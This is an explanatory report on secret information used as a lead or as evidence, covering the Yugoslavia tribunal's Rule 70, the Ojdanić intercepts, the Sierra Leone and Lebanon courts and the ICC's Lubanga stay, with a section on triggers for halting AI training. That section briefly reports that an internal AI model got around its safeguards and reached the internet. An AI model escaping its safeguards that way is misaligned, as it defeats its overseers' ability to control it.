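# Secret information as a lead and as evidence: from international tribunals to rulings on AI training

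## What a lead is, what evidence is, and who decides

International bodies that judge the conduct of states and individuals often depend on secret information from governments. War crimes tribunals, UN sanctions committees and weapons inspectorates have no intelligence services, and the states that do usually attach conditions to what they share. Suppose a state tells an arms inspectorate, in confidence, that another party to the treaty keeps forbidden equipment in a certain warehouse. Inspectors go there and take samples from the floor. The inspectorate must then tell its member states what it concluded and why. It can base its conclusion on the samples alone, or on the samples and the tip together.

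### The terms

A lead is information that a body uses only to decide where to look, whom to ask or what to test. Evidence is information that a decision-maker relies on in its reasons for a finding. One way to tell them apart is to remove the secret information from the written reasons and check whether they still support the finding. Suppose a secret tip prompts an inspectorate to take samples from a warehouse. If the samples prove a breach by themselves, the tip was a lead. If the samples are ambiguous and the inspectorate reads them as proof because of the tip, the tip has become evidence, even if the inspectorate calls it a lead.

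The same satellite photograph can therefore be a lead in March and evidence in June. Judges had to settle this point when the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN set up for the Balkan wars of the 1990s, tried the former Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević. In ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Slobodan Milosevic*, the trial judges distinguished "leads", which let a prosecutor pursue lines of inquiry, from information that the prosecutor chooses to introduce into evidence. In ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002), five appeals judges rejected the trial judges' reading of Rule 70, the court's confidentiality rule, but kept this distinction. They held that the prosecutor's use of the information matters and that the motive of the government handing it over is irrelevant. Once the prosecutor presents the information at trial,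 she is by definition no longer using it solely to find other evidence. The appeals judges also held that a person's knowledge, as well as a document, can be information of this kind.

The provider is the state, organisation or person that hands over information in confidence. Providers are usually governments, though the appeals judges also had humanitarian organisations in mind. The body that receives the information needs the provider's permission, called provider consent, before it can show the information to anyone else. A 2009 ruling requires new consent before an accused person in a different trial may see the same material. The ruling is excerpted in *Rule 70 material*, from the IRMCT, the court that took over the Yugoslavia tribunal's remaining work.

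Disclosure means giving the accused party the material that the other side or the deciding body holds for or against it. In criminal courts the duty covers more than the exhibits the prosecution plans to use. Tochilovsky, a lawyer comparing the rules of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and the permanent International Criminal Court, lists the statements of prosecution witnesses, objects and papers that matter to preparing the defence, and exculpatory information, which tends to clear the accused. The duty to disclose exculpatory information is hard to reconcile with secrecy, because a prosecutor may accept a confidential report only to find witnesses and then discover that part of it helps the defence.

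Independent evidence is evidence that the body has itself obtained or checked and can show to the accused party, such as the floor samples. A binding finding is a ruling that something is true, with legal consequences for those it concerns. A criminal conviction is one, but an inspector's report on the contents of a warehouse is not, even if governments act on it immediately.

### From tip to ruling

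Someone has to receive a tip, investigate it, decide what the facts are and impose any consequences. Different kinds of institutions divide these tasks differently.

| Body | Receives the secret | Investigates | Finds the fact | Imposes the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes tribunal | Prosecutor | Prosecutor | Trial judges | The same judges, by sentence |
| UN sanctions regime | Panel of experts, or the committee of states directly | Panel of experts | Committee of the Security Council's members | The same committee, by listing a person or firm; states then enforce it |
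| International Atomic Energy Agency | The agency's staff | Inspectors and analysts on the staff | Board of Governors, made up of states | The Board, or the UN Security Council if the Board refers the case |

In a tribunal, judges ordinarily see only what the prosecutor presents, so a lead can guide an investigation without ever reaching them. The prosecutor and the judges are separate organs of one institution, but the separation is imperfect because disputes about secrecy can go to the judges. An inspectorate separates these roles less. The staff who read the intelligence may also assess the samples and draft the report, and the states that vote on the report may have seen the intelligence independently.

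Sanctions committees merge the last two stages almost entirely. When a committee lists a shipping company, it finds that the company broke the rules and freezes its assets in the same decision. A government can also supply secret information to a committee and then vote on what that information proves, as it can on the nuclear agency's Board. A government that helps a war crimes prosecutor has no vote on the verdict, which is one reason a tribunal can be stricter with those who supply its information than a committee of states is likely to be.

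### What the provider protects and what the accused party loses

States attach conditions to the information they share because it tends to reveal its source. A released satellite photograph shows how sharp the camera is. A speaker whose telephone call is quoted learns which line to stop using. A report from inside a ministry may narrow the possible authors to four people, which puts the real author in danger. Often the provider is also not free to release the information, because an allied service passed it on under its own conditions.

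Predictability matters as much as secrecy. In the Milošević appeal, a government whose name is redacted from the public ruling complained that the trial judges had withdrawn the rule's protection after the government had already relied on it. The judges had ordered protective measures for its official close to those it wanted, but the government argued that the withdrawal put everything else it had supplied in doubt and left the rule "a dead letter". The appeals judges accepted the underlying point. As the ICTY explained, the rule exists to encourage providers to come forward, and without some promise of protection much of the information would never have reached the prosecutor.

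The accused party objects that it cannot test information it has not seen. It cannot ask when a photograph was taken, whether it shows the right building, whether the translator understood the dialect on a recording, or whether an informant wanted money. Such questions come up routinely in ordinary trials, and they sometimes defeat a case.

Conditions on testimony can harm the defence even when the accused sees the witness face to face. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal wanted to call General Wesley Clark, who had commanded NATO's forces during the 1999 Kosovo war, but the provider of his testimony limited what the defence could ask him. IRMCT's *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70* explains that, to go beyond those limits, the defence would have had to reveal its line of questioning to the provider, which would then have had to tell Clark that he could answer. Clark would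 have come to court prepared, and the defence would have lost the surprise on which cross-examination partly depends. The appeals judges held that a trial chamber could exclude the testimony for that reason, without first showing actual harm to the trial.

Both complaints are legitimate, but either can be abused. A provider can say it is protecting its sources when it is really hiding weak information, and no outsider can tell the difference. A guilty party can demand to see everything in order to identify the informant.

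Some bodies use secret information in a way that falls between a lead and evidence. They publish it but attribute it to an unnamed government, as UN sanctions panels do with phrases like "according to a Member State". The accused party then learns the allegation and can answer it, for instance with a ship's log, which it could not do if the information had remained only a lead. But it does not learn who is accusing it or how the accuser knows.

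How much weight a claim attributed to an unnamed government deserves depends on what other evidence the panel publishes with it. If the panel also prints port records and a commercial satellite image showing the ship at the dock, the claim is just a lead that the panel left in its report. If nothing else supports the claim, the finding rests on the unnamed government's word, which then serves as evidence that the accused party cannot test. Even when the panel cites three unnamed governments, two of them may be repeating a report from the third's intelligence service, and a reader of the published text cannot tell.

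### Training triggers

The same problem would arise for any international body with the power to halt the training of AI models. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers using enormous quantities of data and specialised chips. A training trigger is a condition in an agreement that requires training to stop, or to stay within limits, once somebody rules that the condition has been met. Negotiators can base the condition on the computing power used to train a model or on what the model can do.

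Computing power, or compute, is a count of arithmetic operations. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the running time in seconds. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a run uses 20,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. After 50 days the total is about 0.86 × 10²⁶, which is under the limit. After 60 days it is about 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is over it. A ruling could therefore depend on a ten-day difference in the run's start date.

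Some of what a body needs for that sum is visible from outside. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and chip sales leave commercial records. It is much harder to see what the chips were doing on a given day, because the same building may be training a new model or answering questions from an old model's users. The start date in the example would probably have to come from the operator's logs, an employee, or an intercepted message.

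A compute trigger also measures danger only indirectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification duties and closer tests, with the test results guiding the choice of safeguards. In this report's terms, the paper proposes treating compute as a lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes the related argument that even a treaty cap on compute set below what developers commonly use would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under the cap.

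A capability trigger avoids that weakness because it depends on what the model can do. It might apply to any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided in half of its attempts. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that capability thresholds connect more directly to potential hazards than compute does and are easier to measure than numerical risk, though they can fail to account for how people would use a system after its release. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines "pacing" by when AIs above a specified capability level are created.

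A threshold based on a model's capabilities is harder to verify than one based on computing power. Somebody must get hold of the model and test it, and the score depends on the testers' tools and effort. Testing can't begin until some version of the model exists, whereas an inspector can add up chips and days before a run has finished. A capability also has no heat signature that could be detected from outside. A rival government that learns of one before any official test has probably learned it from a person inside the company or from the company's stolen test results, which a provider will want to keep secret. Finke, writing about the conditions for easing a limit, says that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify, and that even an unambiguous condition may leave signatories without evidence they all trust. The same difficulty applies to the conditions for imposing a limit.

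No international training trigger of either kind was in force at the start of December 2026. The closest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue between the United States and China, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next session and described the main agreed result so far as a channel for communicating about major AI incidents. Such a channel carries warnings but does not stop anyone's training. In the same weeks, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

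The UN is still trying to get talks started. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Researchers have published draft treaties that would limit AI training, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the political will for the treaty it proposes does not yet exist.

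AI companies decided on the 2026 halts themselves. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model by at least six weeks without any such incident. No outside body ruled on either decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to have a body that does. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified government agency to set capability thresholds, which he prefers to caps on compute, but he has not proposed values for them.

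### What to ask of each body

Three questions show how a tribunal, committee or inspectorate handles secret information. The first is who receives it, and whether those people are separate from the people who rule. The second is whether judges, technical staff or governments decide, and whether the provider of the information has a vote. The third is what the accused party sees, which may be nothing, a summary, an allegation from an unnamed state, or the document itself. Disclosure helps the accused far less if it comes after the ruling.

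Sometimes inspectors can find no other evidence. Suppose they reach the warehouse and find it empty, with a new concrete floor. The inspectorate can close the case, and perhaps let a real breach go. It can ask the provider for consent to use the photograph that prompted the visit, though the provider may refuse. It can demand access to more sites and, if the accused party says no, draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against a party because it refuses access or withholds material. Or it can rule on the basis of the secret photograph and ask everyone else to trust its judgment.

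## The Yugoslavia tribunal: a rule that kept state secrets as leads

Under Rule 70 of the Yugoslavia tribunal's Rules of Procedure and Evidence, prosecutors could ask the provider of secret information for permission to use it as evidence. The rule set out what prosecutors could do with the information before the provider agreed, and what the judges could no longer demand afterwards. The judges wrote the tribunal's rules and built Rule 70 in stages. Paragraph (A), from February 1994, protected only each side's internal working papers. The judges added paragraph (B) in October 1994, the present (C), (D), (E) and (G) in October 1995, and (F) in July 1997.

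### What each paragraph did

Paragraph (B) covered information that the prosecutor had received in confidence and had "used solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". She could not reveal the information or its source unless the provider consented. Suppose a government played her a recording in which an officer mentioned a quarry, and her investigators went there and found a survivor, who testified. The defence would have no right to hear the recording, because it had been used only as a lead.

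Even with consent, paragraph (B) required the prosecutor to show information to the accused before giving it in evidence. Under Rule 70, the judges therefore could not rely on an exhibit that the accused had never seen. The government in the example could either keep its recording out of the trial or let the accused hear it.

Paragraphs (C) and (D) applied after the provider consented. Trial judges could ordinarily order the parties to produce more evidence and summon witnesses on their own initiative. Paragraph (C) barred them from using those powers to get more material from the same provider, including by summoning the provider or its representative. Without this limit, a government that released one document would have risked an order for the rest of the file. Under paragraph (D), a witness who introduced the provider's information could decline, on grounds of confidentiality, to answer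 questions about it or its origin, and the judges could not compel an answer.

Paragraph (E) preserved the accused's right to challenge the prosecution's evidence, except where (C) and (D) limited it. Paragraph (F) allowed judges to extend the same protection to information held by the defence. One trial chamber read this as covering only information the defence already possessed, so the defence could not use it to persuade a wary government to hand anything over. Appeals judges corrected that reading in the Naser Orić case in 2004, as IRMCT's *Disclosure under Rule 70* records. Defence lawyers could then ask for the protection in advance and offer it to a possible provider.

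Under paragraph (G), judges could still exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighed its probative value, meaning its power to prove something.

### The witness in the Milošević trial

In 2002 prosecutors wanted to call an official of a government whose name the tribunal removed from the public record. They asked the trial judges to let the government's representative sit in the courtroom, to limit the prosecution's questions to an outline agreed with the government, and to limit cross-examination to the same subjects. The government had authorised the testimony only if its lawyers could attend and advise the witness. A lawyer appointed to assist the court objected that Rule 70 "cannot be used as a policy instrument" to let an outsider control what the judges admit, according to ICTY's *Public Version of the Confidential Decision on the Prosecution's Motion* (2002).

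The trial judges decided on 25 July 2002 that Rule 70 did not cover this witness. They read the words "used solely for the purpose of generating new evidence" as a condition on the whole rule, so paragraphs (C) and (D) protected a witness only if the government had supplied him as a source of leads. The judges were not satisfied that it had. They reasoned that the prosecutors were offering a witness rather than information, that the prosecutors could have found him without help, and that he would only corroborate what they already had.

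The same judges then used their own authority to grant most of the protection anyway. They told the prosecution not to ask about confidential matters, limited cross-examination to the subjects the prosecution raised, allowed questions about the witness's credibility only where the answers would not expose secrets, and let two government representatives into the courtroom. Earlier trial chambers had also been inconsistent. In 1997 the judges in the Blaškić case applied Rule 70 to a similar witness. In 1999 the judges in the Kordić case doubted that it applied to a serving diplomat but imposed similar limits.

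The appeal mattered to the government and the prosecutors even though the witness would have testified under nearly the conditions requested. The government wanted a rule it could count on. The prosecutors objected more specifically that an order made at the judges' discretion lacked the guarantee in paragraph (C), so the judges could still have demanded more evidence or summoned more witnesses.

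The Appeals Chamber reversed the ruling on 23 October 2002. The word "solely" in paragraph (B) refers to how the prosecutor used the information, whatever the provider's motive. The paragraph would therefore protect even a file that a government handed over hoping it would be read aloud in court, as long as the prosecutor used it only to look for other evidence.

Paragraphs (C) and (D) apply only after the provider has agreed to let its information be used at trial, when the information is no longer just a lead. If those paragraphs also required the information to have been used "solely" as a lead, no information could ever qualify. The appeals judges concluded that (C) and (D) require only that the provider gave the information in confidence.

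For this reason, the trial judges' other arguments also failed. A witness could count as information, because paragraph (C) refers to testimony. The prosecutor might have found the man by herself, but a government had still told her about him in confidence. It also did not matter that he confirmed something she already knew.

The prosecutors argued that judges had no authority to decide whether evidence fell under Rule 70, while the government accepted that judges could check. The appeals judges agreed with the government, but they allowed a trial chamber to ask only whether the provider had given the information in confidence. The chamber could rely on the document itself, confirmation from the provider, or the prosecutor's bare assertion. If the material left any doubt, the judges had to invite evidence from the prosecutor and the provider and let the provider submit written arguments.

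This test was easy to pass. It did not let judges ask whether the information deserved secrecy, or whether the provider was using confidentiality to hide a weak source.

### Who could turn a lead into evidence

The 2002 decision set conditions for using a lead as evidence. The provider had to consent, the prosecutor had to choose to present the item, and the accused had to see it first. A recording that had led investigators to a quarry could then become an unchanged exhibit at trial. Judges could exclude it but could not introduce it without the provider's consent.

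The provider kept this control even after a trial had ended. In 2007 the appeals judges ruled in the Krajišnik case, which IRMCT also excerpts, that using material in a different trial required the provider's fresh consent, even if the first trial had used it as evidence. A document that supported one man's conviction could therefore be withheld from the trial of his subordinate.

The objection that an outsider would control the evidence reflects a danger that the provider will choose what the judges see. Suppose an intelligence service has twelve recordings of a general. In three he gives orders to expel villagers, and in nine he objects to those orders. The service gives the prosecutor the three and consents to their use. Under paragraph (C) the judges may not summon the service to obtain the other nine. If a member of the service testifies, he may decline under paragraph (D) to answer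 questions about where the three came from. The judges then form a false picture of the general, even though the three recordings are accurate.

The appeals judges called the trial judges' concern about abuse understandable and answered it with two safeguards. One was the power to check whether the provider had really given the information in confidence. Such a check can expose a prosecutor who invokes Rule 70 for material that was never secret, but it does not help against the intelligence service, which did hand over its three recordings in confidence.

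The other safeguard, exclusion under paragraph (G), is much stronger. The judges can refuse the three recordings if the provider's conditions make them unfair. A prosecutor who expects a refusal has a reason to press the provider for looser terms. The 2007 appeals ruling that upheld the exclusion of General Clark's testimony rested on paragraph (G). The same year, appeals judges at the UN's tribunal for Rwanda ruled, in a decision excerpted by IRMCT, that a provider's restrictions could take effect only after the trial judges had determined that those restrictions would not undermine a fair trial.

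But exclusion depended heavily on the trial chamber. Clark had already testified against Milošević on terms connected with an October 2003 decision. According to ICTY records, Milošević's court-assigned lawyers were asking in February 2006 to recall Clark for more cross-examination and to have those terms changed.

Excluding the three recordings also would not give the general the nine missing ones. If the prosecutor has other witnesses to the expulsions, the general still faces their testimony without the proof that he objected. Paragraph (G) protected an accused person from a one-sided account based on secret material, but it gave him no way to obtain the other side.

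### The intercepts General Ojdanić asked for

Dragoljub Ojdanić was chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav army during the Kosovo war. Prosecutors charged him, with the former Serbian president Milan Milutinović and others, over the deportation and killing of Kosovo Albanians. He believed that NATO governments had listened to his telephone calls, and from November 2002 he asked NATO and its members for the recordings. By 2005 he had narrowed the request to calls between 1 January and 20 June 1999 that bore on four issues, such as whether he had tried to prevent or punish war crimes. He wanted calls between himself and 23 named people, and calls in which officials or officers mentioned him. He argued that recordings made at the time by the side he was fighting would establish what he had said far better than his own memory six years later.

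Several governments offered some help on their own terms. Canada had found material that might fit the request but would release it only under Rule 70. The United States searched only for information it considered exculpatory, and it also offered certain material under Rule 70. Ojdanić refused, because a state that supplied a recording under Rule 70 could stop him from playing it at his trial.

The trial judges agreed with him. In ICTY's *Decision on Second Application of Dragoljub Ojdanic for Binding Orders* (2005), they held that an accused who needs material for a fair trial may seek an order for it and does not have to depend on a state that keeps the "final say" over its use. They ordered Canada, Iceland, Luxembourg, the United States and NATO to produce the intercepts. According to Ojdanić, Canada then handed over three documents. The United States and NATO appealed.

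A state had much more protection when it provided material under Rule 70 than when the court ordered it to produce the material. Against a court order, a state could object only on grounds of national security, and the judges decided whether to accept the objection and what protection to grant. The party that received the material then chose how to use it. Under Rule 70, a state did not have to justify secrecy, and it controlled whether the material was used "for evidence generation purposes only or also as evidence at trial", according to the ICTY's *Decision on Request of the United States of America for Review* (2006).

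The appeals judges ruled on the American request on 12 May 2006. They rejected the argument that Ojdanić had asked for too much and agreed with the trial judges that a state may not cut a request down to the documents it thinks favourable to the accused. But the tribunal's rules required anyone seeking an order to first take reasonable steps to get the material voluntarily. The judges held that an accused who turned down the same material when a state offered it under Rule 70 had not taken those steps, so they set aside the order against the United States. They invited the two sides to resume negotiating.

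The appeals judges also overturned the trial judges' view that it was irrelevant who had first collected the information. Intelligence services share material on the understanding that the service that obtained it decides who else may see it, which lawyers call the originator principle. The appeals judges accepted that the United States would lose its partners' trust if it released their secrets, and they held that a properly drawn order would leave such material out. Ojdanić could instead ask the originating states directly. This works only if the accused can guess which states those are, and Ojdanić had a short list, the members of NATO.

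Three days later the judges set aside the order against NATO as well. IWPR's *Appeals Chamber Rules on Ojdanic Documents* (2006) reported that the alliance had argued that it had no means of gathering intelligence and that anything it held remained under its members' control. But the judges ruled that the tribunal could issue binding orders to international organisations as well as states. IRMCT's *Applicability to NATO as an international organisation* excerpts their reasoning that states should not escape their duty to cooperate by acting together. Cogan (2007), in *Cooperation with international tribunals*, observes that NATO had denied holding any of the intercepts and that the judges could have decided the case on that alone. He suspects that they wanted to establish their authority over international organisations.

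Nobody outside the governments learned from these rulings whether the United States had recorded Ojdanić. American lawyers argued that either answer would do harm. Confirming a recording would reveal that American services could intercept particular people in a particular place, and denying one would let an adversary know that its countermeasures had worked or that the services had never had the ability.

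The judges did limit Rule 70, writing that states must not treat it as "a blanket right to withhold" documents that a trial needs. If a provider refused consent, the party holding the material could ask to show it to the judges alone, in a closed hearing. The prosecutor could do the same with exculpatory information that a provider would not release. The judges could then take whatever measures justice required, but could not force the material into evidence or override the provider's other protections. ICTY put this in a footnote. It partly answers the example of the nine recordings, provided that the service has given them to the prosecutor, because the judges cannot examine recordings that the service has kept in its own archive.

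Cogan points out that the tribunal's judges had no security clearances. In his view, American officials therefore could not have given them the intercepts, even in a closed hearing with the protections the rules allowed.

Cogan is also suspicious of Ojdanić's motives. Lawyers call it graymail when a defendant demands secrets in the hope that a government will abandon the case rather than reveal them. One of Ojdanić's lawyers, Peter Robinson, had published a novel in which a Serbian warlord's lawyer plans to do this, and the warlord shares Ojdanić's first name, Dragoljub. The novel does not prove that the request was insincere, and a recording of Ojdanić objecting to the deportations would have been excellent evidence for him. By August 2006 he was asking the United States, NATO and Clark for information under Rule 70, the route he had earlier refused.

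Other intercepts reached the tribunal's judges without this difficulty. Bosnian army intelligence officers had listened to Bosnian Serb officers in July and August 1995, and transcripts of those calls featured prominently in the trial of General Radislav Krstić. Bosnia had much to gain from exposing its wartime opponents, while the United States had a worldwide listening system to protect. The intercepts that reached the judges therefore depended partly on what each provider stood to lose by releasing them.

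### Sierra Leone and Lebanon

The Special Court for Sierra Leone, a joint court of that country and the UN, based its rules on those of the Yugoslavia tribunal but changed this one. Its version required the provider's consent in writing and dropped the paragraph that let the defence offer the same protection. In place of paragraph (G), it referred to a general rule against evidence that "would bring the administration of justice into serious disrepute". On its face, that sets a higher bar for exclusion. In the court's *Decision on Prosecution Appeal Against Decision on Oral Application* (2006), the appeals judges called the provision wide enough to cover any case that paragraph (G) would have covered.

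The appeal concerned a UN human rights officer who had worked in Sierra Leone from 1998 to 2001. He was willing to testify but not to name the people who had talked to him. A majority of the trial judges refused to guarantee that he could withhold the names. They reasoned that Rule 70 protected whoever originated the information, and the officer had only received it. The appeals judges followed the Milošević decision and reversed the ruling. They held that the provider is whoever gave the information to the prosecutor, since a report may draw on a whole community in which each person knew only a little. Hearing the officer in closed session would not have been enough, because he had to be able to promise his sources anonymity when he spoke to them and could not know then what a later court would order.

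The defence had objected that it could not assess the officer's account without asking where it came from. The appeals judges replied that the trial judges could consider the missing sources when they weighed his remaining evidence. That evidence resembled an allegation that a UN panel attributes to an unnamed member state, except that the accused could at least cross-examine the person repeating it.

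The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, set up to try those behind the 2005 killing of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, adopted its *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* (2009) in March of that year. Rules 117 to 119 covered secret information. Its statute directed the judges to follow both the Lebanese code of criminal procedure and the highest international standards. The tribunal's president, in the *Rules of Procedure and Evidence Explanatory Memorandum* (2009), took those standards to mean the rules of the earlier tribunals, including Sierra Leone's. By 2009, the states that founded the International Criminal Court had already written a lead-only rule into its treaty, in Article 54(3)(e), where the word "solely" describes the terms on which the prosecutor obtains the information.

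## The International Criminal Court: the Lubanga trial halted over confidential documents

On 13 June 2008, judges at the International Criminal Court halted the case against Thomas Lubanga Dyilo, ten days before his trial was due to start. Lubanga had led an armed group in the Ituri region of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and prosecutors accused him of conscripting, enlisting and using child soldiers in 2002 and 2003. The court's prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, held more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence. He had promised the organisations that supplied them to keep them secret, and he could not show most of them even to the judges.

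### Two duties in one treaty

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the court, allows the prosecutor to keep some material confidential but requires him to disclose evidence that helps the defence. Under Article 54(3)(e), which its drafters based on the Yugoslavia tribunal's Rule 70, he may promise not to disclose material that a provider gives him in confidence, if he obtains it "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". Only the provider can release him from this promise. Under Article 67(2), he must give the defence, as soon as practicable, any evidence in his possession or control that he believes "shows or tends to show the innocence of the accused", mitigates the accused's guilt, or may damage the credibility of the prosecution's evidence. In case of doubt, "the Court shall decide". A separate rule lets the defence inspect documents material to preparing its case.

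Suppose the prosecutor receives a UN field report in confidence, and it describes commanders ignoring Lubanga's order to send children home. He must either break his promise to the UN by giving the report to the defence or withhold something he would normally have to disclose. The appeals judges described this dilemma in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) and traced it to the moment when a prosecutor accepts material on condition of secrecy.

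An accused person at this court depends heavily on what the prosecutor has collected. In a July 2004 lecture to the court's prosecutors, Tochilovsky pointed out that at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals the defence lawyer was mainly responsible for gathering material to answer the charges. This court's prosecutor, by contrast, must investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. He advised the office to plan for disclosure from the start of its investigations. Moreno-Ocampo had opened his investigation in Congo the month before the lecture.

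### Confidential by default

The prosecutor received many UN documents before he opened that investigation, and more afterwards, while he still did not know whom he would charge. An agreement between the court and the UN, in force from October 2004, allowed the UN to give him documents solely for generating new evidence and to forbid him to show them to other organs of the court, including the judges. A later memorandum applied these terms to every document that the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo handed over, unless a senior UN official specified otherwise in writing.

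Lubanga's lawyers said that about 55% of the material from the Congo investigation was confidential, as were about 8,000 documents in his own case. They told the appeals judges that the prosecutor did not contest these figures. They also complained that none of the sources had given reasons for wanting secrecy, and that one document covered by an agreement was public.

In October 2007 the prosecution told the trial judges that the UN was "very well prepared to lift the restrictions". By the end of March 2008 providers had refused consent for 181 documents and had not yet answered about 35 more. On 3 April the judges ordered the prosecutor to show them the documents. He replied that the providers had not agreed to that either, and a few days later said he could not even supply summaries. In May the judges promised to pass nothing on without consent. Several providers then let them see 32 redacted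 documents, but the UN still declined.

In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), the trial judges put the final count of items the prosecutor was withholding at 207. About 95 were potentially exculpatory and 112 were material to preparing the defence. The UN had supplied 156 of the items. It had just released two to the defence and was willing to discuss giving the judges "elements of information" from another 33. Negotiations over the other 121 had produced nothing.

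By the prosecutor's own description, some of this material concerned the central issues in the trial. It included indications that Lubanga had a mental condition, had acted under duress or in self-defence, had tried to demobilise child soldiers, or had too little command over the people who committed the crimes. The prosecutor told the judges that such evidence could in principle affect the verdict but assured them that none of it would, an assurance they could not check. The appeals judges later wrote that evidence of weak command "could have a fundamental impact" on whether Lubanga was guilty.

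The prosecutor gave the defence similar material from sources that had not demanded secrecy, but the trial judges doubted that this could ever be adequate, because the accused has a right to both the confidential document and its substitute. He also suggested that where a missing document was critical, the judges could infer that a disputed fact was true or untrue, or he could drop the charge. To draw such an inference against the prosecution, the judges would have needed to know which fact the document concerned, and he had said that he could not describe the documents to them.

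The judges therefore imposed a stay, an order suspending the whole trial. They held that a criminal court should not begin a trial it already knows will be unfair. A stay did not require a finding that the prosecutor had acted in bad faith. The judges imposed it "with great reluctance", partly because the victims would lose their chance to be heard and to seek reparations.

### What makes a document a lead

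The trial judges blamed the way the prosecutor had collected the documents. At a hearing in May 2008, the presiding judge, Adrian Fulford, asked whether the agreements covered only "lead evidence". "Not at all," the prosecution's lawyer answered, explaining that the prosecutor had never intended to receive the documents only as leads and that the UN had understood this. The prosecutor wanted to get the documents as quickly as possible, choose the ones he wished to use at trial and then ask permission to use them. The judges called this "the exact opposite of the proper use" of Article 54(3)(e), and "a wholesale and serious abuse".

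On appeal, the prosecutor argued that the trial judges had invented a distinction between lead or springboard material, which the article could cover, and incriminating or exculpatory evidence, which it could not. In his view, the article set out how he could use documents without going back to the provider, not which kinds of documents it covered, and he could ask for consent to any other use. He added that he could not have known which documents would clear a suspect before he had chosen the suspects, and that organisations working in an ongoing war would not have shared the material on other terms.

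The appeals judges unanimously dismissed the appeal on 21 October 2008. They accepted that a prosecutor cannot always predict how he will use confidential material. They also found that the trial judges had not rigidly separated leads from evidence, since the trial judges had recognised that a lead could later become evidence with the provider's consent. But they held that the prosecutor could rely on the article only to generate new evidence. He may accept a UN report under the article to help him find witnesses and later ask to use it in court, but he may not accept it as an exhibit and seek permission afterwards.

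Under Rule 70, the test had been how the prosecutor used the information, which a judge could check afterwards. Article 54(3)(e) instead depends on what the prosecutor intended when he obtained the information. Intentions are hard to check, but the prosecution's lawyer had stated them in open court.

Appeals judge Georghios Pikis agreed to dismiss the appeal but disagreed with the trial judges' reading. He saw nothing in the article that limited the kind of document a prosecutor could receive. If a confidential document is itself proof of something, he wrote, the prosecutor's duty is to gather evidence corresponding to its content, for instance by interviewing its author or the people it names. The agreement forbids him only to reveal the document and its contents. A prosecutor who does not gather such evidence will be "stranded" with material he cannot disclose.

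Judge Pikis's reading is more practical, because the same report can both point to a witness and prove a fact. It also weakens the prosecutor's position, because he had to investigate exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances and so should have followed up the documents that favoured Lubanga. If his investigators had found the author of the imagined field report and taken a statement, the defence could have received the statement while the report stayed secret.

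Three victims taking part in the appeal argued that the prosecutor had no duty to disclose the confidential material, because Article 67(2) requires the disclosure of "evidence" and confidential material cannot be evidence until its provider consents. Under this reading, he could have kept a document from the defence by accepting it as a lead. The appeals judges rejected the argument because it would have let him withhold large amounts of material without any control by a court.

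The victims' argument points to a weakness in any lead-only rule, which protects an accused person from being convicted on secret information but not from being convicted because secret information stayed out of the trial. The judges could have convicted Lubanga entirely on testimony given in open court and still have been wrong because a confidential UN report in the prosecutor's files contradicted the witnesses. Removing secret information from the written reasons would not reveal the mistake, because the reasons never contained any. The appeals judges wrote that a trial in those circumstances would have left "a lurking doubt" about whether the documents would have changed its course.

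### Review by judges alone with the prosecutor

The appeals judges said that when confidential material may help the accused, the prosecutor must bring it to the trial judges in a hearing without the defence present. In the imagined case, the trial judges would read the field report about Lubanga's commanders. They could not order the prosecutor to give it to the defence, because they must respect the promise of confidentiality.

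The judges then decide whether the prosecutor would have had to disclose the report if he had obtained it without conditions. If so, he should ask the UN for its consent and tell it what the judges have ruled. If the UN still refuses, the judges must decide which measures, if any, can make up for the missing report. The prosecutor had listed options such as finding similar evidence, giving the defence a summary, formally accepting the relevant facts, and amending or withdrawing the charges. In the example, he might concede that the commanders had disobeyed Lubanga. If no measure is enough to make the trial fair, the judges can stay it.

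This procedure follows the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. In *Rowe and Davis v. United Kingdom* (2000), that court held that a trial is unfair if the prosecution itself weighs the importance of concealed information to the defence against the public interest in secrecy. In *Jasper v. United Kingdom*, decided the same day, it treated the trial judge's continuous review of the need for disclosure as an important safeguard. The accused may therefore be denied a document only if someone independent of the prosecution has read it.

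Nobody represents the accused in the closed hearing, and a judge may not notice that a date in a patrol report supports his alibi. Judge Pikis thought the accused should be the one to evaluate exculpatory evidence and how it might help him. He also doubted that the trial judges had any legal basis for promising to keep the documents from the accused.

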